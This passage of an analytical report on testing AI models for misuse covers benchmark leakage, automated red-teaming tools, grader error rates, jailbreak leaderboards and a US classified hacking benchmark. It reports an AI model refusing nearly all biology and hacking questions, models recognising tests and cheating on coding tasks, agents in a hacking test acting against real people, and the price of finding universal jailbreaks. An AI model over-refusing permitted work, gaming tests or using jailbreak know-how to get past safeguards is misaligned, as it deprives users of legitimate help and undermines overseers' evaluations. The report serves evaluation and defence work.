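The anchor items also have to resemble the rest of the test. *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating* (2024) warns that the method depends heavily on the quality of the anchors and how they relate to the main test. If the anchor items are all short puzzles and the new items are attacks on whole networks, a model could improve a lot at one without improving at the other. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which links versions of a test in different languages, picks as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changes least between languages. A benchmark builder could do something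 similar over time, keeping as anchors the items whose ranking changes least from one group of models to the next.

### When the shared items leak

Now suppose the 30 shared tasks leaked and Model B saw them in training. Its real ability is still 1.0, but it solves 27 of them instead of 22. The formula puts its ability at ln(27/3), or about 2.2, so the builders conclude that it would have solved 90 of the old tasks instead of 73.

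The leak also inflates the scores of later models. Model B solves half of the new tasks, so the builders will also set their difficulty at 2.2. Model B did better on the old tasks because it remembered them, but the calculation attributes the gap to the new tasks being harder. A later Model C that never saw the leaked tasks and solves half of the new ones will also get an ability of 2.2, when it should be 1.0. Simulations of human exams have likewise found that leaked anchor items raise everyone's converted scores, including those of honest candidates.

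As with other leaks, the error overstates the danger on a capability test and understates it on a safeguard test. It can also accumulate across versions. If a builder links each quarterly version only to the one before, and leaks add 0.3 to every link, the trend will rise by 1.2 in a year even if the models don't change.

Exam boards look for leaked or otherwise unreliable anchors by checking whether any item's difficulty has changed. O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues, who work for two American medical boards, explain in *How much item drift is too much?* that they flag an item if its difficulty changes by more than 0.6 on this scale, which is enough to raise a success rate from 50% to about 65%. They usually flag fewer than 15% of their anchors. This check works well when a few items leak, because those items stand out from the others. It would miss the leak in the example, where all 30 tasks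 became easier together, just as they would if the model had really improved.

AI evaluators can run a better check, mostly unavailable to exam boards, by giving the new test to an old model. Unlike a person, who learns and forgets between exams, a stored copy of Model A has the same ability as last year, and it can't have trained on tasks that didn't exist when it was trained. Model A should solve about 7 of the 70 new tasks if their difficulty is 2.2 and about 19 if it is 1.0, so a result near 19 would reveal the leak.

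Evaluators can also use old models as the link, without any shared items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) does this within a single benchmark, and notes that it's rarely feasible to have every human candidate answer every question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link whole benchmarks this way. They apply the formula above with each benchmark in place of an item, and estimate the abilities of 179 models and the difficulties of 38 benchmarks from 1,324 scores. The formula depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so they have to choose a zero point, and they use the difficulty of WinoGrande. Google DeepMind funded the work, and Epoch AI uses it for its general index of AI capabilities.

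Linking through models has limits too. The old model has to be available and unchanged, but some companies update a model without changing its name. Testers have to give it the same tools and computing power as before. It also has to solve some of the new tasks, because testers can learn little about the tasks' difficulty from a model that scores zero on all of them. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A single ability score also hides differences between skills. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images. For misuse, it would be safer to link tests only within the same area, such as hacking or biology.

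### Who pays for upkeep?

Most of the money spent on updating a benchmark goes to writing new items, paying experts for baselines, rerunning old models and keeping the private items secure, all of which must be done for every version. The statistics cost little, since Ho and colleagues' calculation takes a few seconds on a computer.

Academics have little reason to take this on. McGregor and colleagues attribute the poor longevity scores mostly to the goals of the benchmarks' builders, who are largely academic researchers. Conferences strongly encourage these researchers to publish their data so that others can reproduce the results. McGregor and colleagues give the example of the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where they also published BenchRisk. BetterBench, an earlier checklist for judging benchmarks, gives credit for making test data accessible, which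 is good for science but shortens the test's useful life.

Career incentives probably also discourage updates. A researcher can spend a year building a new benchmark and get a paper that others will cite, while spending that year replacing a quarter of the items in an old one may produce nothing to publish. Once the original team moves on, often nobody is responsible for the benchmark. Competitions protect their items better, but many end on a fixed date.

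AILuminate scored well partly because its makers want businesses to rely on it, and a test that saturates at once has no business value. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on it, which few university groups could match. Gray Swan also has a commercial reason to keep its tests current, since a respected public tracker helps it sell private tests. But anyone relying on either one's results has to trust an organisation that depends on the AI industry. Joint industry tests would spread the cost without removing that dependence. Public funders could avoid it by paying for several years of new items and reruns when they commission a benchmark.

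## Can automated testing keep up with new models?

Experts need weeks to write and mark a set of test items by hand, so developers increasingly use AI models for both. This makes it easy to repeat a known test on every new model. Automated tests are much worse at measuring rare failures and at finding kinds of misuse that nobody has described yet.

### From a threat to a score

*A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system from Microsoft. Experts on a harm write conversation templates with blanks for details such as the topic. One AI model plays the user and talks to the system under test. GPT-4 then grades each conversation using the experts' guidelines. The tested system's defect rate is the share of conversations that meet the experts' definition of a defect, such as violent content with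 a severity of at least 7 out of 10.

A misuse test can work the same way. To test whether a chatbot will help with cloned shops like the Joann copies, for example, the developer's staff would first write down who commits the fraud and what they need from a chatbot. A model would turn that description into several hundred requests that differ in shop, language and wording, and a program would send them to the chatbot. Another model would grade the replies, and people would check a sample of the grades. The developer would repeat the test whenever it changed the chatbot's model or filters. It should also save the replies. A new grader can change the score even if the chatbot is the same, and regrading the old replies would show this.

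Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, needs only a plain-language description of what to investigate. It holds conversations with the model being tested, grades them and passes the most worrying ones to people. Anthropic first tried it with 111 such descriptions on 14 models. Petri mainly looks for bad conduct by the model itself, such as deception, but it also tests whether a model cooperates with harmful requests. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

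### Thousands of tests for a few dollars

*Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) describes a system that generates test questions from written policies. A model splits each policy into single prohibitions and rewrites them as logical rules. A program then links the people, objects and actions in these rules into a network and follows random paths through it. A model turns each path into a question. The system used 16 policies from nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents to produce 28,660 questions in under five hours for $70.52, or about a quarter of a cent each.

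Tests of agents take more work because the agent needs tools and a situation to use them in. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote seven scenarios for each of 16 types of unsafe behaviour. A model then wrote 100 more of each type, and the team kept the best 60 of each, for a total of 1,072 scenarios. In one, an agent that handles building permits reads a summary saying that every inspection is complete, but the records show that the fire inspection isn't. The team tested 12 models in 25,728 simulated conversations of up to four turns.

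Bloom, another Anthropic tool, writes new scenarios for whatever behaviour a researcher describes. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used it to build tests of four behaviours in a few days, then ran them on 16 models. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 in total.

Models can also help before testing starts. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that reads an application's code and drafts a map of possible attacks for a person to review, at an average of $7.78 and nine minutes per application. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes another that turns reports on real attackers into tests of a company's defences for about $0.35 each. The paper compares this with 5.1 months per scenario for a library that experts write by hand, a figure that is the average time between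 the library's releases. Nobody has published how many hours of work a scenario takes.

### Do the grades match people's?

Developers usually check an automated grader by comparing its grades with people's on a small sample. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) did this for hacking. Security experts and several AI models graded the same runs of a hacking agent against a list of yes-or-no requirements. One requirement might be that the agent never touched a machine outside its permitted targets. The runs averaged 138 actions. The best AI grader cost about $9 per run, and a weaker one cost $0.82, roughly 115 times less than a person. The most recent check is in *DailySafe* (2026), a safety test built on everyday conversations that include images.

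| Source | Grader | What people also graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magooda and colleagues | GPT-4 | 266 answers, scored 1 to 5 for how well they kept to a source text | 60% identical, 80.5% within one point |
| Caldwell and colleagues | Best of several models | Runs of a hacking agent | F1 score of 0.83 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | 40 conversations | Correlation of 0.86 |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 160 agent conversations | 78.1% agreement |
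| *DailySafe* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 conversations | 89.7% agreement on safety |

(An F1 score combines how many of the grader's passes were right with how many of the true passes it found. A perfect grader gets 1.)

These results don't show a trend, because the tasks and the measures differ. Some of the disagreement between graders and people also arises because people disagree with each other. In the ForesightSafety-SAGE check, two people gave the same label 80% of the time, about as often as the grader agreed with a person. But these people were students who each graded an average of 80 conversations in two hours, or one every 90 seconds, so their labels are an unreliable standard. Even when both students agreed, the grader differed from them 15% of the time.

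### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and the model never gives a harmful reply. If the true rate of harmful replies is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.001. So the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, n tests with no harmful replies give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. If users made a million such requests a day, the model could still give nearly 1,000 harmful replies a day.

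Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a test conversation with 5,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens would cost $0.15. Excluding grading, 3,000 of these conversations would cost $450, and 3 million would cost $450,000.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, and machine-written tests often aren't. If the 3,000 tests are variations on 30 scenarios and the model treats all variations of a scenario alike, the developer has effectively run 30 tests, and the limit rises to almost 10%. The limit also applies only to requests like those tested, and attackers can choose different ones.

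Asking each question only once misses some failures, because a model's replies vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful reply to one request (0.3%) when they sent each request once, and at least one harmful reply to 17.9% of the requests when they sent each 10,000 times.

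Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate these small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. They change the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful replies more often, collect replies from this altered version, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered version. A reply that is 100 times as likely from the altered model counts as a hundredth of a reply. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

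In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from a small test. They estimate how likely each request is to produce the harmful behaviour, look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add requests, and project that growth to up to 1,000 times more requests. The forecast still depends on the test requests resembling those users will make.

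### When most flags are false

Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and that the grader catches every harmful reply but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 replies, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are not. The grader flags all 100 harmful replies and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 20 of every 21 flags are false. A developer who counted every flag as a harmful reply would report a harm rate of 2.1%, which is 21 times the true rate.

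In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open models with five methods and collected 6,642 replies that the StrongREJECT grader had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them, or about 22%, to be harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear.) Four other graders were barely better than chance at separating harmful replies from harmless ones in a balanced set of these replies. Graders would probably do better on ordinary replies, because every harmless reply in this set had already fooled one grader.

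Repeated attempts increase the chance of a false flag. One of the attacks tries up to 10,000 altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that a grader scores as most harmful. If the grader wrongly flags just 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one reported success against a model that never gave a harmful reply. This may have inflated Angell and colleagues' figures too, since they also used StrongREJECT's grader, although with a stricter cut-off.

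Graders also miss harm. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 replies and found that the grader had missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones. The paper gives these as error rates of 9.6% and 3.7%, but those are shares of all 270 replies. Its other figures imply that about 195 of the replies were harmful and 75 harmless, so the grader got about 13% of each group wrong. Its flags were right 94% of the time because most of the replies were harmful. With the same error rates, more than 99% of its flags would be false on a model that gave one harmful reply in 1,000.

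### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If people check enough replies to establish how often the grader is wrong, a developer can correct the overall rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for failure rates:

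true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that the grader flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful replies that it flags. If a grader with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 12% of all replies, the true share of harmful replies is (12 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 8.2%.

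The correction works well for common failures but badly for rare ones. In the earlier example, the grader flagged 2.1% of replies and its false-positive rate was 2%. If the human check had estimated that rate at 1.9%, the corrected harm rate would have been twice the true one, and an estimate of 2.1% would have made it zero. To measure the false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check about 75,000 harmless replies. They could much more quickly read the 2,098 flagged replies and count the harmful ones, though they would still not see any harm the grader missed.

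A weak grader causes a different problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that if the grader flags harmful replies only slightly more often than harmless ones, the bottom of the fraction is close to zero, and small errors there change the answer enormously. Magooda and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the same reply five or seven times and took the most common grade. That reduces random variation, but it multiplies the cost and doesn't fix a mistake the grader makes every time.

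Each major model release needs its own human check of the automated grader, which limits how much time automation can save. Developers could reuse the error rates measured on an earlier model if the grader made mistakes at the same rates on the new model's replies, even if one model were more harmful than the other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives reason to doubt that the rates stay the same, since the graders' accuracy changed with the model, the attack and the subject.

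### What more tests can't supply

Running more tests won't reveal a threat that all of them leave out. Lu and colleagues' questions come from company policies, so they mostly cover what companies have already thought to forbid. Lu and colleagues compared these questions with older benchmarks, counting an old question as covered if a new one was close enough to it in meaning. For SOS-Bench, a specialised benchmark, coverage was 95% by the loosest of their three standards and only 9% by the strictest. The new questions probably touch on the same broad subjects without the specialist detail. ThreatForest can draft a threat model quickly, but it matches attacks to frameworks of known techniques, so a person still has to think of techniques nobody has recorded.

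Experts also have to decide what counts as harm. Magooda and colleagues warn that a badly written definition may go unnoticed, because the pipeline still produces a defect rate that looks as precise as any other. In biology, a grader that can't tell a workable plan from one with a fatal error will rate both equally dangerous. Human graders can have the same weakness. The people who labelled replies for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model was trying to comply, so they could count malicious code as harmful even if it would never run.

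A low score can also mean that the automated attacker was poor. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models they had instructed to behave oddly, including one that was meant to become increasingly peppy. With most models playing the user, Bloom scored this model about 6 points higher than a normal one on a 10-point scale, but with GPT-5 the gap was 1 point. A low limit on turns can reduce the score too. When Jia and colleagues raised the limit from four turns to ten on 180 scenarios, the share of unsafe results rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. For failures that build up over a long task, it rose from 62.9% to 80%.

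For this reason, it is still worth paying skilled people to attack models, as Gray Swan does in its contests. A developer can then have a model write hundreds of variations on each successful attack, which is the kind of work automation does best. Neither the contests nor the variations measure how much time and money a determined attacker would need, so the developer has to estimate that separately.

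### The cost of realism

Jia and colleagues simulated all their agents' tools in software, so a wrong action could do no damage and every model faced the same conditions. They acknowledge that real deployments are more ambiguous and that real tools sometimes fail. They suggest moving some scenarios to test copies of real applications, and eventually to monitored real work with a person approving any risky step. Each move needs more engineering and supervision.

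Realism also matters because models can recognise tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added countermeasures for this along with 70 new scenarios. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, then gave Petri the instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments. The tests' "realism win rate", a measure of how hard they are to distinguish from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated on their coding tasks about as often as before, so in this case the less realistic tests had not been misleading. Outside testers often lack the deployment material that developers have.

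Realistic tests of agents also need containment and constant supervision. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes agents in a hacking test acting against real people and organisations online. After the incident, the institute began adding stricter internet controls and live monitoring.

### Testing a model that won't answer

Automated testing doesn't help when testers can't get answers from the model. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, filters checked every prompt for hacking, biology, chemistry and AI engineering, and flagged prompts never reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. The programming interface, which most testers used, returned a refusal, and the tester could retry the prompt on Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure.

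*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of biology and hacking questions. On the science test GPQA, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. Only a separate log recorded the switch, so a tester who didn't check it would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private puzzles for 30 days.

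The article concludes that it had become impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. It adds that testing without the filters wouldn't settle the matter, since the public can't use that version. This second point is less convincing for misuse, because an attacker may get past the filters. In June, outsiders could evaluate only the model's safeguards, not its capabilities. They learned that the filters were very broad, but not how much help someone would get by evading them.

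Testers can at least publish separate results for the questions the model answered, those a substitute answered and those that went unanswered. They should also date the results, because Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time. Regular retesting also puts testers' accounts at risk. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended. Developers can remove both obstacles by giving vetted testers protected accounts and an unfiltered version of the model, as they already do for AISI.

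## Who should build and run shared tests?

Developers mostly choose their own misuse tests, which makes their models hard to compare and lets them publish whichever results look best. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained that developers reported results from a "relatively narrow and idiosyncratic" set of benchmarks. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which evaluators had used on state-of-the-art models by March 2024. The obvious remedy is a shared test, run on every developer's models under the same conditions.

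### What sharing gains and what it risks

If every model has to take the same test, no company can pick a flattering one. When companies choose their own tests, one could make an average model look unusually safe by publishing only its best result. If the model takes ten tests, each with the same amount of random error, its best result will typically be about one and a half standard deviations above average by chance alone.

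Sharing tests also saves money and specialists' time. The biology test LAB-Bench cost an estimated $2.9 million, so eight companies that each built an equivalent would spend about $23 million in total. They would also compete for the same few specialists to write and check the questions.

Somebody has to decide what a shared test covers and what counts as a good score, and the companies being tested have the strongest motive to influence those decisions. Even without cheating, their staff could sincerely argue for leaving out a category of harm that is difficult to define and expensive to prevent.

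If companies all rely on one test, they will all miss whatever it leaves out. An industry that used only the text-based AILuminate, for example, would not learn whether its models can produce fake sexual images. Developers also have more reason to train for a test that everyone watches, and if its items leak, every developer's results become unreliable. Leaks become more likely as more organisations hold the items. If each of 20 organisations has a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 33%. Attackers could also use a leaked answer key from a weapons test.

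How serious these problems are depends on who writes the items, who sees them, who runs the test and what follows from a bad result. AILuminate belongs to the industry consortium MLCommons. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026, and the testing company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index in December. The US government has a classified benchmark for hacking.

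| Test | Who writes the items | Who sees them | Who runs it | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | MLCommons, with staff from AI companies among its contributors | MLCommons keeps the official prompts private | MLCommons | A low grade |
| AI Security Leaderboard | FAR.AI, using AI models and hired experts | FAR.AI and its experts, while affected developers get transcripts | FAR.AI, through the developers' ordinary paid services | A low public ranking and a published price for breaking the model |
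| Safety Index | Outside researchers for four parts, Artificial Analysis for the fifth | Anyone, for the four public parts | Artificial Analysis | A low public score |
| US classified benchmark | Government agencies | Cleared officials, who may share assessments with developers | Government agencies | The government asks for early access to the model |

### What industry bodies do well

Developers know more than anyone else about how people try to misuse their models, because they can read the logs, and industry bodies can draw on that knowledge. The drawback is that some members of MLCommons, one such body, also make the models it grades.

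In February 2026 MLCommons published a taxonomy of jailbreaks that work in a single message, which it said was "not a Benchmark release". The taxonomy was meant to fix a problem that comes before any benchmark: organisations test different sets of attacks but describe the results in the same words.

Suppose a model fails against 5% of attacks of one type and 40% of another. A test with 90 attacks of the first type and 10 of the second will give a failure rate of 8.5%, while a test with 50 of each will give 22.5% for the same model. Both testers could truthfully say they had measured resistance to jailbreaks.

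MLCommons' taxonomy sorts attacks by how they manipulate the model, with rules that put each attack in exactly one category. Testers can then show an auditor which categories they covered and give a separate result for each. MLCommons recommends checking automated graders category by category too, because a grader with a good average can still misjudge nearly every attack of one type. The taxonomy leaves out attacks spread over several messages. MLCommons plans to extend its framework to prompts that combine text and images.

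Outside researchers can join MLCommons' working groups, which gives some protection against capture, though in practice people whose employers pay for their time can probably do more of the work. The Frontier Model Forum is more exclusive because its members are leading AI developers. The Forum has proposed a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

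Consortia are well suited to setting definitions and scales because these are published. If a developer tried to bend a definition in its own favour, rivals and outsiders could see it and object. They would be much less likely to notice if a consortium quietly dropped a few difficult items from a private test.

### A price for breaking safeguards

FAR.AI measures safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to get past them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, and recombined them automatically. They tried the combinations on 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and hacking. A combination counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

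They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

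These results make a strong case for shared tests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, says that developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its own predecessor. A company could report steady progress this way and still be far behind its rivals. The progress can also be uneven. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other areas. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 overall.

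Attackers can also choose between models. If three companies' models refuse to help with a weapon but a fourth company's model can be made to help for $58, the refusals mostly protect the first three companies' reputations. This argument is weaker when the fourth model is much less capable, and the leaderboard doesn't measure capability. Human checkers on the project counted an answer as a success if it was specific and consistent enough for an expert to judge its accuracy, even if it was inaccurate.

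Across the two vulnerable models and five areas, the random search's success rates ranked the weak spots in nearly the same order as the expert's did (a rank correlation of 0.93). So a simple automated test can rank safeguards reasonably well, but it poorly predicts how well they would withstand a skilled attacker. Only 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's.

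### What the price leaves out

The two clean results don't rule out universal jailbreaks. With no successes in 1,000 random tries, the true share of combinations that work could still be about 0.3%. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so that would mean roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because they cost too much to run at this scale, although they tend to work best on well-defended models.

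Britain's AISI lets its testers adapt their methods. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the institute had broken every system it tested. Safeguards were improving, though, as the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so developers can't expect safeguards to improve automatically as models become more capable.

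FAR.AI's counts may also be too low because its automated grader missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample checked by people, and 33% of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67%, below the 75% bar. They can't have been spread that evenly, because the team did find universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but finding none on Grok 4.5 is still weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. The grader's false-positive rate was only 2.3%, so the bad results for Grok and Gemini are more reliable than the good ones.

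The price is also based only on harmful requests, so Fable 5's clean result may be partly due to its very broad filters. A model that refuses everything would do perfectly on this leaderboard, so a good price doesn't show that the safeguards are well designed.

All seven models that FAR.AI tested run on their developers' servers. AISI found models with downloadable weights about 15 times easier to break, so a leaderboard that leaves them out can't show which model an attacker could use is weakest. The July results are also old. By November, Gray Swan's public tracker had reports on Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra.

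### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. A developer meets it if no known or easily found version of the listed attacks can reliably produce usable help with the five kinds of harm. Every defence this requires is publicly described, and more than one rival already uses it.

A fail is much more informative than a pass, because it means a company has left out protections that its competitors have shown to be practical. A company that passes may still be open to attacks that aren't on the list. FAR.AI acknowledges this and describes the standard as a floor.

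Training to the test does less harm here than elsewhere. A developer that trains its filters on thousands of combinations from the published list blocks the attacks an amateur is most likely to try, which is the purpose of the standard. However, the leaderboard's prices would become less informative, because they would reflect how well the developer had prepared for FAR.AI's toolkit. Regularly adding new attacks would help.

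FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. At present, a company that fails suffers only bad publicity, which has little effect on a company that doesn't depend on a reputation for safety. FAR.AI privately sent the affected developers full transcripts, but outside testers have no assurance that developers will fix the problems. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI and worked on the leaderboard.

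### Scoring harmless requests too

Artificial Analysis accounts for overly broad filters in its Safety Index by testing models on both harmful and harmless requests of the same type. The score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. If the score were a weighted average that counted refusals double, a model that refused everything would score 67, while a model that handled 90% of each kind correctly would score 90.

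Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any filters in place. It runs downloadable models itself without filters, as an attacker could. This is a sensible way to compare what attackers face, but an attacker can also retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing, so the scores for these models probably still overstate how well they resist misuse.

AI companies helped decide what the index covers. Artificial Analysis developed the underlying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both make models, and had support from 24 other organisations, including the model developers AI21 and Reflection. The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out manipulation, bias and privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context, and postpones sexual images made without consent to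 a later version.

This limit makes the marking easier to defend, but it also shows how organisations acting in good faith can all miss the same harms. When they have to agree on a list, they will tend to choose the harms that are easiest to agree about. The index would exclude the cloned Joann shops by design, for example.

Companies can also supply the tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a separate index of how well AI agents find and fix vulnerabilities, using three benchmarks that include contributions from industry partners, including IBM and NVIDIA. A company has a conflict of interest if it contributes a test on which its own models may be ranked, even if it never exploits that conflict.

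FAR.AI measures safeguards by a price, Gray Swan by the chance of a break in one attempt, and Artificial Analysis by the balance of refusals and answers, and nobody can convert one measure into another. A company can therefore advertise whichever of the three rankings it does best on, which brings back some of the choice that a shared test was supposed to remove. Companies still have less choice than before, because the testers publish the results whether or not the companies like them.

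### Executive Order 14409

The US government's test measures how dangerous a model could be, regardless of its safeguards. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' hacking abilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

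The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

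The order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The order sets no standard for a covered model's safeguards and no penalty for a bad result. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the scheme could miss a dangerous model if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing budgets, although a good classified benchmark needs the same constant upkeep as any other. The government would also create an attractive target for spies by collecting sensitive details about several companies' models in one place.

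Developers may have less freedom to decline than the word "voluntary" suggests. On June 26, before the framework existed, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration, and warns that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. The administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Companies that have seen competitors restricted in this way have good reason to volunteer. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

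If the critics are right, the scheme would have fewer gaps than the Congressional Research Service feared, because developers would hesitate to stay out of it. But it would also be a licensing system without usual features such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

### A framework nobody can read

The agencies met their August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework itself was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Some secrecy toward the public is normal in national security, but here the companies under test got to see rules that independent critics could not.

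Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's case. The group supports rigorous testing of advanced models, but objects that the executive branch is deciding which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. It also accuses the administration of having used regulation to reward and punish companies. As the plaintiff, the group has an interest in stating its case strongly, but the government cannot show that the accusation is wrong while the process is secret.

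Protect Democracy describes the framework as covering models whose developers don't release their code. If so, downloadable models may be exempt. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to AISI, which needs access to American companies' models.

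In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. But on October 30 the government refused to release anything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its list of 30 records, which come to 60 pages:

- The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31.
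- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, from May, is the only record that the government cites on its legal authority.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are nearly all emails to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The emails begin on June 25, the day before OpenAI confirmed the limited release of GPT-5.6, so officials were approving customers more than a month before they had finished the rules. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists. An organisation that isn't already a customer of a leading AI company may therefore have little chance of being chosen.

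The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information, although it was reportedly unclassified in August. Either officials classified it afterwards or the earlier description was wrong. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

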